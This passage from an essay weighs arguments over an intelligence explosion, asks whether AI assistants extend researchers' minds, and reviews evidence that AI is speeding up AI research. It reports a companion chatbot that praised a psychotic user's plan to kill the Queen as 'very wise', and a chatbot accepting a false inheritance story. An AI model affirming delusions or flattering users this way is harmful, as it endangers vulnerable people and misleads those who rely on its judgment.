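Chollet also says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky calls this startling and imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times as fast as ours while their computers stay the same. He guesses their research might go 50 times as fast. He thinks giving today's researchers computers a thousand times as fast would speed up progress by at most a factor of five.

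These figures are hard to combine. Suppose researchers spend all their time either thinking or waiting for computers. Thinking must take up about 98 percent of their time for faster brains to give a factor of 50, but waiting must take up about 80 percent for faster computers to give a factor of five. Yudkowsky isn't contradicting himself, because he offered five only as a maximum and expected the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments. But the result depends heavily on how far researchers can rearrange their work to avoid waiting. Still, Chollet's argument holds only if faster brains make almost no difference, which is very hard to believe.

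Chollet has another reason to doubt that better brains would help much. People with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional control over the world, so he concludes that their surroundings limit them more than their brains do. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all very similar, so we can learn little about a much better brain from the differences between them. By the same reasoning, he says, we could conclude that no human could walk on the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. This seems a decisive objection to treating the range of human ability as a limit. A clever person raised without language or books might achieve very little, as Chollet says, but a chimpanzee raised with books still wouldn't become a scientist.

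Yudkowsky's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. After playing against itself for three days, it surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many generations. That is strong evidence against the idea that a machine must absorb human knowledge slowly. But Go is unusually convenient to learn this way, because a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside it, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. AlphaGo Zero also relied on chips and software that people had made, although it did without human knowledge of Go.

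Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game that Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, won against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains often combine badly, partly because speech is a slow connection. This may be true of choosing a chess move, which one person can do alone, but it is less true of work that people can divide, as navigators do when they take bearings on several landmarks at once.

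Some of Chollet's premises were reasonable in 2017 but are false now. He said that AI systems were extremely specialised, citing Go and image classification. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI systems have since produced a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. They have also drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Chollet expected civilisation to take centuries to develop superhuman AI, an estimate that now looks far too long.

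Events have not entirely supported Yudkowsky either. He listed protein folding among the problems that a superhuman general AI might solve. But a team of people built AlphaFold, a specialised system that is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. That advance did not require a general superintelligence, and it fits quite well with Chollet's picture of people and machines improving things together.

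### Can an AI take over our tools?

Even if Chollet is right that most of our intelligence lies in our tools, an AI might be able to use the same tools, and then his first premise would be a reason to expect faster progress. If most of what makes people intelligent were in their brains, an AI would have to reproduce it from scratch. But much of it is in books, mathematics and software, which a computer can read. A person spends years at school learning to use a small part of this material, while Genewein and colleagues say a language model can take in several books in seconds.

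An AI can also pass on its complete memory, whereas a navigation team loses what its sailors know when they leave. Identical AI systems can pool the adjustments that each makes while learning. For these reasons, Genewein and colleagues find it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually develop much faster than ours. But they note that a system can't always learn to make good decisions from a record of someone else's experience alone.

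Redesigning the tools may bring larger gains than copying them, because people made most tools to suit human eyes, hands and memories. Norman's number game, for instance, is easier for people as noughts and crosses but easier for programs as arithmetic. An AI could keep the information in a tool but change its form. AI systems have already translated Bun, a program with 500,000 lines of code, into another programming language in less than two weeks. Others have found faster ways to multiply matrices and better circuits for computer chips. AI runs on chips and spends much of its time multiplying matrices, so it can use these improvements to make more.

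There are two good reasons to doubt that taking over our tools would make an AI as intelligent as we are with them. Genewein and colleagues describe the first, which comes from N. Lawrence. People think much faster than they can communicate, so they need compact ideas about the world to plan and to explain things to one another. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data may never need to form such ideas. Models that learn from human writing seem to pick up many of ours, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

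The other reason is that many tools are not information. An AI can copy the design of a cyclotron instantly, but somebody still has to build the cyclotron, and copying the design doesn't make the experiments run faster. Chollet's warning about bottlenecks is strongest here. He says that when one part of a system improves quickly, the other parts hold it back. Yudkowsky replies that clever agents find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. He adds that an AI able to design proteins to order might build its own machinery and stop depending on most of what people make.

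The wheat example shows that people can eventually overcome a bottleneck, but they had centuries to do it. The protein example is speculative. Progress seems more likely to be uneven, with the fastest gains in fields such as mathematics and programming, where an AI can copy nearly every tool and check its results on a computer. A laboratory that grows neurons in a dish would speed up less, because the neurons won't grow any faster.

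The fact that people think with tools doesn't settle whether there will be an intelligence explosion. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the idea rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't supported well enough, and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism. Chalmers says that much depends on whether a more intelligent designer can produce a correspondingly more intelligent system, and that he has no knockdown argument.

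### An explosion among many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas agree with Chollet that human intelligence is collective, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think an intelligence explosion is already under way:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together, not from better individual brains.
2. AI systems learn from human communication and now work in groups, so they continue this sequence.
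3. So the next leap will come from many people and machines interacting, not from one machine improving itself.

Evans and colleagues support the first premise with a brief history. Among primates, intelligence rose with the size of the social group. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how they affected the whole economy, but the accounting system still worked. Like the members of Hutchins's navigation team, he did a small job in a system that achieved more than he could have alone.

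The history is selective. Human brains are much larger than those of other apes, so better individual brains surely played a part too. The history also gives no basis for predicting how long each leap should take. Even if every earlier leap was social, the next could take ten years or a thousand.

For the second premise, they cite research that two of them did with other colleagues on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reads like a discussion between people who question and correct one another from different points of view. By deliberately strengthening this pattern, the researchers found that it helps explain why such models do better on hard problems. The pattern emerged when developers rewarded the models only for correct answers.

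This is good evidence that discussion helps with reasoning, even inside one model. But it also weakens the case that people must take part, because all the voices in the discussion come from the same machine. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, can also copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results. Evans and colleagues say that humans will stay involved, and want that to happen, but their evidence would fit a society made up only of machines just as well.

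Whether an intelligence explosion involves one mind or many may not matter much to its speed. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says he doesn't care whether a system is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies.

The difference matters more for keeping AI under control. Evans and colleagues propose institutions like courts and markets, with clear roles for people and machines, in which some AI systems check others. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination. Such checks would make little sense if a single machine held all the power, but they could work among many systems with different owners and purposes.

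They imagine eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, there would be 125 for every person on Earth. If each agent asked one question a day and each answer took ten minutes, each person would spend almost 21 hours a day answering. Most agents would therefore have to work without asking, or people would become the slowest part of the network.

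## Can an AI system be part of a researcher's mind?

A researcher may spend most of a working day exchanging messages with an AI assistant that searches papers, drafts code and keeps a record of what she decided last week. This kind of assistant didn't exist when Clark and Chalmers invented Otto and his notebook, but we can still apply their conditions to it.

Clark writes in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", meaning systems that smoothly take in non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how we think about both the threats and the promises of AI. Long multiplication and speed bugs make his claim about human nature hard to dispute. But Rupert could accept it too, since a person and a tool can form a hybrid system without the tool being part of anyone's mind. To find out whether an AI assistant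 is part of someone's mind, we have to look at how people use it.

### Is the assistant there when she needs it?

The philosopher Paul Smart applied the conditions of availability, easy access and trust to the web in *Extended Cognition and the Internet* (2017), and most of what he says also applies to AI.

A smartphone is roughly as portable as Otto's notebook, but the notebook contains his information, while the phone usually has to fetch it from elsewhere. Smart therefore concludes that the information, not just the device, has to be available. Most AI assistants have the same weakness because they run in a company's data centre. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds with online AI become vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks.

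A short outage doesn't seem enough to disqualify an assistant, since sleep makes the brain unavailable every night. It is more worrying that a company can change an assistant without taking it away. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) retells a story by the philosopher Robert Clowes about an Otto who keeps a list of his favourite places in an app. When the company upgrades its service, it replaces the lists of free users like Otto with a general top ten, which it couldn't do if he kept his list in a paper notebook. Otto keeps visiting his "favourites" without realising that he didn't choose them.

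Smart argues that distance alone can't stop a computer on another continent from being part of someone's mind. In a thought experiment adapted from Daniel Dennett, surgeons move a man's hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, to a jar on the other side of the world and connect it to the rest of his brain through the internet. If he behaves as intelligently as before, it would be odd to say that his hippocampus was no longer part of his mind.

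AI assistants do well on ease of access. Smart complained that ordinary web pages often bury a fact in other material. But when he asked Apple's Siri for Charles Darwin's date of birth, it replied almost at once. Today's assistants answer a far wider range of questions. But easy access alone can't make those answers the user's beliefs, just as easy access to a library book doesn't make its contents the reader's beliefs.

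Otto's notebook held the address before he looked it up, but an AI assistant often composes its answer only when asked, and may word it differently or contradict it the next time. Before the researcher asks, there may be no stored answer that could count as her belief or that she could have endorsed in the past. Human memory also partly reconstructs what it recalls, so the difference is not absolute. But if someone gave a different address for the museum each time we asked, we would hesitate to say that she believed any of them.

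An AI assistant is therefore a better candidate for part of a person's thinking, like the Tetris button, than for a store of her beliefs, like the notebook. When she uses it to rearrange an equation while she keeps track of what the equation is for, it does a step she might have done in her head.

### Otto doesn't check his notebook

The most troublesome condition is automatic endorsement. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people should check what a language model tells them. They cite 2024 research in which models usually stated confidence between 80 and 100 percent whether or not they were right. They also describe automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams go wrong. A model used well therefore fails the condition, and they conclude that "it is consulted, not extended".

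Checking an assistant's answers matters in research because even a small error rate adds up over many answers. Suppose an assistant is right 95 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and an analysis depends on 20 of its answers. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the researcher checks every answer and corrects four in five errors, each answer is right 99 percent of the time, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 82 percent.

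A careless researcher comes closer to meeting the condition than a careful one, as with the engineer who trusts her instrument completely. So whether a tool extends a mind depends partly on what its users do. Smart makes this point about the web, and he thinks philosophers have too readily assumed that people check what they read there.

People can trust their own records too much. New Scientist describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers slipped in an extra word, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. They trusted the altered list much as Otto trusts his notebook.

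Clark's condition also allows some checking. Kourken Michaelian objected that the brain checks its own memories before accepting them, so a ban on all checking would exclude ordinary memory too. Clark replies that information from a notebook may go through the same automatic, unconscious checks as a memory, but he rules out treating the notebook as something to examine deliberately. A researcher could therefore meet the condition while still noticing that a number looks wrong, but not while opening every paper the assistant cites.

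Most researchers probably trust an AI assistant with some tasks and check its work on others. The same person might accept a corrected spelling without a thought and spend an hour checking a statistical test. For that researcher, the assistant seems close to being part of the mind for spelling, but remains something to consult for statistics. Margondai and colleagues are right about work where mistakes have serious consequences, at least until assistants are reliable enough that checking them is no longer worth the time.

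### Extending, outsourcing and learning

Margondai and colleagues instead prefer the idea of a cognitive extender, which doesn't require automatic endorsement. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders*, define this as something outside a person that is coupled to her and helps her think, and whose benefit disappears entirely when she loses it. An AI extender is one that uses AI. The paper distinguishes extending a person's thinking from doing the job for her and from teaching her to do it.

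Translation can work in any of these ways. Someone who hands a whole novel to a translation program has outsourced the job. Someone who studies the program's translations until she can produce similar ones herself no longer needs the program for that. The program is an extender when someone who knows a little of both languages works through the text with it, giving it the easy sentences, correcting it where it makes no sense, and learning where it tends to fail. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that the person and the program together can do much better than either could alone.

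Researchers can measure whether a program fits the definition. Suppose a translator manages 10 good pages a day alone and 16 with a translation program. If she returns to 10 when she loses it, the program was an extender. If she drops to 8, it was still an extender, but her own skill has declined. If she manages 13, she has kept half the gain, so the program was partly a teaching tool and doesn't fit the strict definition. This is close to the distinction Salomon, Perkins and Globerson drew between effects with a technology and effects of it.

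An extender must also lack autonomy. If the program pursued the task by itself, Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call the arrangement a collaboration at most. An AI agent that works alone on a research question for a day is therefore not an extender, however much the researcher depends on it. The same model could be an extender for someone who used it line by line. As AI systems become able to do longer tasks alone, more of their work will probably count as outsourcing rather than extension.

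Hernández-Orallo and Vold assume that extenders are literally part of the mind, but their definition is still open to Adams and Aizawa's objection that coupling alone doesn't prove this. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement* considers another possible description, which Rupert could easily accept, that AI lets people behave as if their natural intelligence had improved.

The distinction matters more for deciding who owns the work and who is responsible for it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that if an assistant is an extender, whatever the person makes with it should belong to her alone. They also expect manufacturers to use the same reasoning to avoid blame. Where the law forbids a fully automatic system, a company could put a person in front of it and call her an "extended" human responsible for its mistakes. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend certifying extenders only after testing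 what happens to users when the tool changes or stops working.

### When the suggestion comes before the thought

An AI assistant may also affect what a person is trying to do. In the opening example of *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025), someone at a conference calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word for what is wrong with his writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse". The speaker finishes the sentence with that word, and the opinion is still the speaker's own. AI systems that complete text and code now make suggestions like this all the time.

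Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the word "midtention" for cases where a system's suggestions become part of how someone intentionally makes a thing, and she still has some sense of being its author. Midtention falls between an intention that forms within a person and a process that extends outside her. They compare older tools to a potter's clay, which affects the shape of the pot but has no plan for it, and generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands.

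They describe midtention along two dimensions. Width is how much the system takes into account, from just the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the system's contributions mix with the person's. Ordinary conversation and the exchange of finished drafts are at the shallow end, and a device connected to the brain would be at the deep end. In midtention, which lies between them, the system supplies a word or a line while the person is still forming the thought.

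Smooth use, such as Otto's easy use of his notebook, is usually a sign that a tool has become part of its user. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo doubt that this holds for AI. Pérez-Verdugo gives the example of a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements. The racket may feel like part of the player's arm, but it partly determines some of her strokes. Similarly, a writer may feel that every sentence is hers when she would have written something else without the AI's suggestions.

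A sense of authorship is weak evidence of who did the thinking. Suppose a researcher types "The difference is probably due to" and the assistant suggests "temperature". She accepts the word because it sounds reasonable, and spends a week testing thermometers. If she had finished the sentence herself, she might have tested the new batch of chemicals instead. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. A researcher could find out how much the suggestions influence her by writing down her own guess before she sees the assistant's.

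They thought that generative AI might be reaching its limits, in which case midtention would not spread very far. AI has kept improving since. But agents that finish whole tasks alone are at the shallow end of their scale, so more capable AI won't necessarily mean more midtention.

### Shared delusions

Osler argues that if remembering and reasoning can take place across a person and an AI system, then misremembering and delusion can too. She imagines a version of Otto who relies on a chatbot's record of their old conversations. The chatbot lists the nonexistent "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" among his favourite places, perhaps with a generated picture of him inside, and Otto now seems to remember being there. In Osler's view, the false memory belongs to the whole process of remembering, not only to the chatbot.

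Her main case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. For weeks he had discussed the plan with a companion chatbot called Sarai. When he said he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and it called his plan "very wise". Doctors found that he was suffering from psychosis. The delusion started with Chail, and the chatbot affirmed it and helped him develop it.

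Osler thinks Sarai let Chail record and work out his ideas, as a diary might have, while also seeming to him like another person who agreed with them. People rely on one another to check what is real, for instance by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. A chatbot can appear to provide that reassurance, which a diary can't.

One case can't show how much difference the chatbot made, since Chail was seriously ill and might have acted without it. Osler notes that people with delusions often don't act on them, and she calls it speculative to suggest that the chatbot's agreement turned his belief into action. She also holds that the danger doesn't depend on accepting distributed cognition, because the chatbot's replies were just as harmful if the delusion was only in Chail's head and the chatbot merely fed it.

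A much milder version could easily happen in research. Osler says that when she asked the chatbot Claude how to recover a huge inheritance her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepted the story and gave her advice. A scientist who asks why a treatment works may likewise get several plausible explanations of an effect that doesn't exist.

Agreement is useful only if good ideas receive it more often than bad ones. Suppose 50 of a researcher's 100 ideas are good. An eager assistant approves 48 of the good ideas and 45 of the bad ones, so only 52 percent of the ideas it approves are good, hardly better than choosing at random. A stricter colleague approves 40 good ideas and 15 bad ones, so 73 percent of the ideas she approves are good. She rejects more good ideas than the assistant does, but her approval is much stronger evidence that an idea is good.

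Companies can make their AI systems less flattering and better at checking facts. Osler doubts that this will be enough, because a system often has only the user's account of what happened in her life. Researchers can at least give an assistant their data and published results to compare, but it still has to rely on their account of things that nobody recorded, such as how carefully they cleaned the equipment.

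Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, warn against the opposite mistake. They accept that chatbots have harmed people but object to treating anyone who has long conversations with one as confused. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users, many protested. Bye and Kuhlmann say others took the protests as evidence of dependency instead of asking what the users had lost. Their complaint is fair, because the length of a conversation doesn't show whether the ideas in it are sound. A researcher can test her ideas against something outside the conversation, such as a new experiment.

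### Can a language model have an extended mind?

If a person's mind can include a machine, perhaps a machine's thinking can include things outside it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, explored this by building a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions in the manner of Andy Clark. They didn't retrain the language model. Instead they gave it an outside memory, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

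1. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, almost 980,000 words, and cut them into 7,931 paragraphs.
2. Another model turned each paragraph into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that paragraphs with similar meanings got similar lists.
3. When someone asks a question, an app turns it into numbers too and finds the 20 closest paragraphs.
4. The app sends these paragraphs and the question to the language model, which writes the answer.

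They compared answers to 20 questions with and without this memory. When asked "Who is Otto?", the plain model gave the Germanic origins of the name, while Digital Andy described the man with the notebook. Digital Andy could also answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, although a version that searched whole sections instead of paragraphs could not. But the plain model's answers improved a lot when they told it to impersonate Clark, so it must have learned some of his philosophy in training.

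This makes Digital Andy less like Otto, who can't remember the address without his notebook. Smart and colleagues reply that Inga could use a notebook too. If she looks up the address and acts on what she finds, it shouldn't matter that she could have remembered it. The outside memory would play no role only if the model didn't use the paragraphs and answered from information it already contained.

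Smart and colleagues find a different problem more serious. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the language model in Digital Andy doesn't decide to search. The app does the searching and then calls on the model, so one could equally call the model part of the app's extended thinking. They therefore conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, though they say that not all three of them think this problem matters. Newer systems avoid the problem because they can decide for themselves when to search or use a calculator.

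By the same standard, an assistant that offers words before its user asks is a weaker candidate for part of her mind than one she turns to when she needs it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, however, regard such unrequested help as the more intimate kind. Smart and colleagues could partly agree, because they allow that a helper who anticipated Otto's needs might still count as part of his extended thinking.

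### What an index adds to a memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so how it finds things in an outside memory matters. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, works out how much an index helps. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The memory consists of *N* pages, each small enough for the model to read in one step.
- The model needs one particular page.
- Without an index, it knows nothing about a page until it has read it.
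- With an index, each step correctly narrows the search to one of *b* groups of pages.
- The cost is the number of pages read, including pages of the index.

The number of reads is then

```
without an index:  N at worst, (N + 1)/2 on average
with an index:     at most log_b(N), rounded up, plus 1
```

Here log_b(*N*) is the number of times one must divide *N* by *b* to reach 1. If there are 1,000 pages and each step of the index divides the remaining pages into ten groups, three steps narrow the search to 100 pages, then 10, then 1. The model then reads that page, which makes four reads in all. Without the index it would need about 500 reads on average, assuming the page is equally likely to be anywhere.

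The difference grows when a model keeps adding its own notes. Suppose it writes one page and looks up one page at each of 1,000 steps. It reads about 250,000 pages in total without the index, and at most 4,000 with it. In general, the total grows with the square of the number of steps without the index, but only slightly faster than linearly with it.

The mathematics would also apply to a person looking through a library. It measures only the work of finding things, not how well the model reasons about them. If a model spends half its effort searching, even a perfect index can at most double its speed, because the index does not reduce the other half. Mainen likewise says that the theorem matters little for problems where the hard part is the calculation. The counts also leave out the work of building the index and keeping it correct.

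Mainen tested the theorem mainly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. The model had to find a random four-letter code among up to 500, stored ten to a page. It typically read 21 pages when 500 codes were in random order, but only one when it had an index, not counting the index itself. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, it misled the model much as a false entry in his notebook would mislead Otto. The share of correct answers fell to 58 percent, compared with 94 percent with no index.

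With 500 codes, GPT-4o-mini did no better with sorted pages than with unsorted ones. Sorting lets a reader open the book in the middle and rule out half of it at once, but the model lost track of where it had looked. The newer GPT-5.4 searched sorted pages almost perfectly, though it still needed about five times as many reads as with an index.

When the encyclopedia entries covered familiar subjects, the model often answered from its training instead of using the index, which wasted a great deal of effort. Smart and colleagues said that an outside memory would stop being part of the system in this situation. Mainen recommends having language models build indexes, because that requires understanding the material, and having ordinary programs follow them.

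### People as part of a machine's thinking

The outside resource could also be a person. Smart calls this "human-extended machine cognition", and Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender also allows it. For example, an AI agent running an experiment might ask a technician whether the cells in a dish look healthy. If a camera and an image-recognition program answering that question would count as part of the agent's processing, the parity principle suggests that the technician's glance should count too.

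The conditions on coupling are harder for a person to meet, because the technician goes home at night and the agent may have good reason to check what she reports. She also has her own aims, so by Hernández-Orallo and Vold's test of autonomy she is collaborating with the agent unless her part is so small that she makes no real decisions.

An AI agent may extend a researcher's thinking, or she may extend its processing. Who chose the experiment and who can reject the result are more useful tests of this than who starts each exchange. In a single afternoon she may ask the agent to find a paper and it may ask her to choose between two samples, so judging by who starts the exchange would reverse their roles from one request to the next. A researcher who chose the experiment and can reject the result is still directing the work, however many questions the agent asks her. If she only reports what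 she sees in the dish, she is more like the sailor at the alidade, who can read a bearing correctly without knowing where the ship is.

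## Does AI assistance turn researchers into upgraded improvers?

A researcher who directs AI agents and can reject their results may finish far more work than she used to. She is an upgraded improver only if some of that work goes into better tools and those tools make the next improvement easier. Most good measurements of AI assistance concern programmers, because their work leaves detailed records. Programming is a large part of AI research, so these measurements are a reasonable place to start.

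### Much more code, somewhat more software

AI seemed to slow experienced developers down in an early 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

That result is now out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though either figure could be due to chance. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable because developers kept some tasks out of the trial. In a survey, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

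Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two of the 20-hour kind. If she submits only the eight, the measured saving is 4 percent. Over all ten, AI cuts 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47 percent. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It is looking for other study designs because fewer and fewer programmers will agree to do half their work by hand.

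In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers for 28 months at a mid-sized software company that adopted AI throughout. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its developers the goal of doubling their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

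Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months, and cautiously estimated a 1.46-fold gain from AI. The extra work seems to have been real. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, the share later reverted stayed flat, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. But nobody measured the added code's value.

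By their ninth month of using AI, the heaviest users were producing about three times as much, while light users had gained nothing. This could mean that people get better at using AI with practice, or just that productive developers use it more. AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three new model releases, though one might expect a jump each time if better models kept making their users faster. But only a few dozen developers were still working without AI by the last release, so the comparison is weak.

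The company's gains came with higher spending and more work for reviewers. Monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, though the tool still cost little compared with a developer's salary. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and left written comments on 21 percent, down from 39 percent.

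In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined what the extra code led to, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes to a program, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases by only 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, and total app use didn't rise.

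Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. That is low. A standard formula shows what it implies, if we give the two kinds of effort equal weight just for illustration:

```
output = ((A^(−3) + H^(−3)) / 2)^(−1/3)
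```

Here *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 raises output to 1.24, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it only to 1.26. With *A* at 2.8, a 20 percent increase in human effort raises output from 1.24 to 1.47. Once AI is plentiful, nearly all further gains have to come from human effort, as with the toolmaker whose tools couldn't shorten her 20 hours of deciding.

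Code review appears to be one of these human steps. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI agents made reviews slower, with more comments and more requests for changes. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, people commented on a smaller share of the work. Both are ways of coping with too much code. Careful review delays the work immediately, while lighter review avoids that delay but leaves any mistakes to be dealt with later.

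*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate, a 3.6 percent increase in online code contributions, even though AI was writing an estimated 29 percent of Python functions in the United States. It also suggests that programmers who use AI move more readily into unfamiliar kinds of software. That could matter more to an improver than speed, because she might try a method that would otherwise have taken her months to learn.

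Programmers with AI are therefore producing more, but few of them are improving the AI they use. The company that set out to double its output sells customer support software. Its developers can finish a feature in half the time without making the next AI model better, much like Yudkowsky's clerks who process insurance claims faster. A company that makes AI models is a better place to look for a loop in which AI helps improve AI.

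### Faster progress inside an AI company

Anthropic builds the Claude models and uses them in its own research. Its co-founder Jack Clark reported in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies now wrote code entirely through AI systems. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much difference this made. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

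METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measure is an index of scores on many standard tests, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

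METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI has added 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. So AI makes the research about 1.67 times as fast (2/1.2). If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the same reasoning gives about 1.3 times. Both figures leave out whatever help AI was already giving in the earlier period.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence of upgraded improvers. People used AI to improve AI, and the improvements then came faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Still, METR calls its 80 percent figure substantially uncertain, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. An upgrade in the strict sense also means less work for a comparable improvement, which a faster pace alone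 doesn't show. That work includes the high cost of running large numbers of agents.

The scale of the index matters too. If every point stands for the same percentage improvement, twice as many points a year means that growth has sped up in percentage terms, as Good's argument requires. If points are easier to earn near the top of the scale, the doubling means much less. Nor does this acceleration guarantee another, although METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent one over the next year. Readers can't check METR's reasons because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

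Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on hidden evidence. But outsiders can examine only the weaker part of the case. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing all of it might not settle the matter.

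Anthropic's statements show why outside access is useful. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of that time were low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

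A real acceleration seems likely, though its size is much less certain. METR took no payment for the assessment. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation.

### Agents that fail when they work alone

If AI were speeding up AI research this much, one might expect it to be able to do some of that research by itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access, and computers for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

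They rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, but not because of the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues had asked for predictions. Most had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

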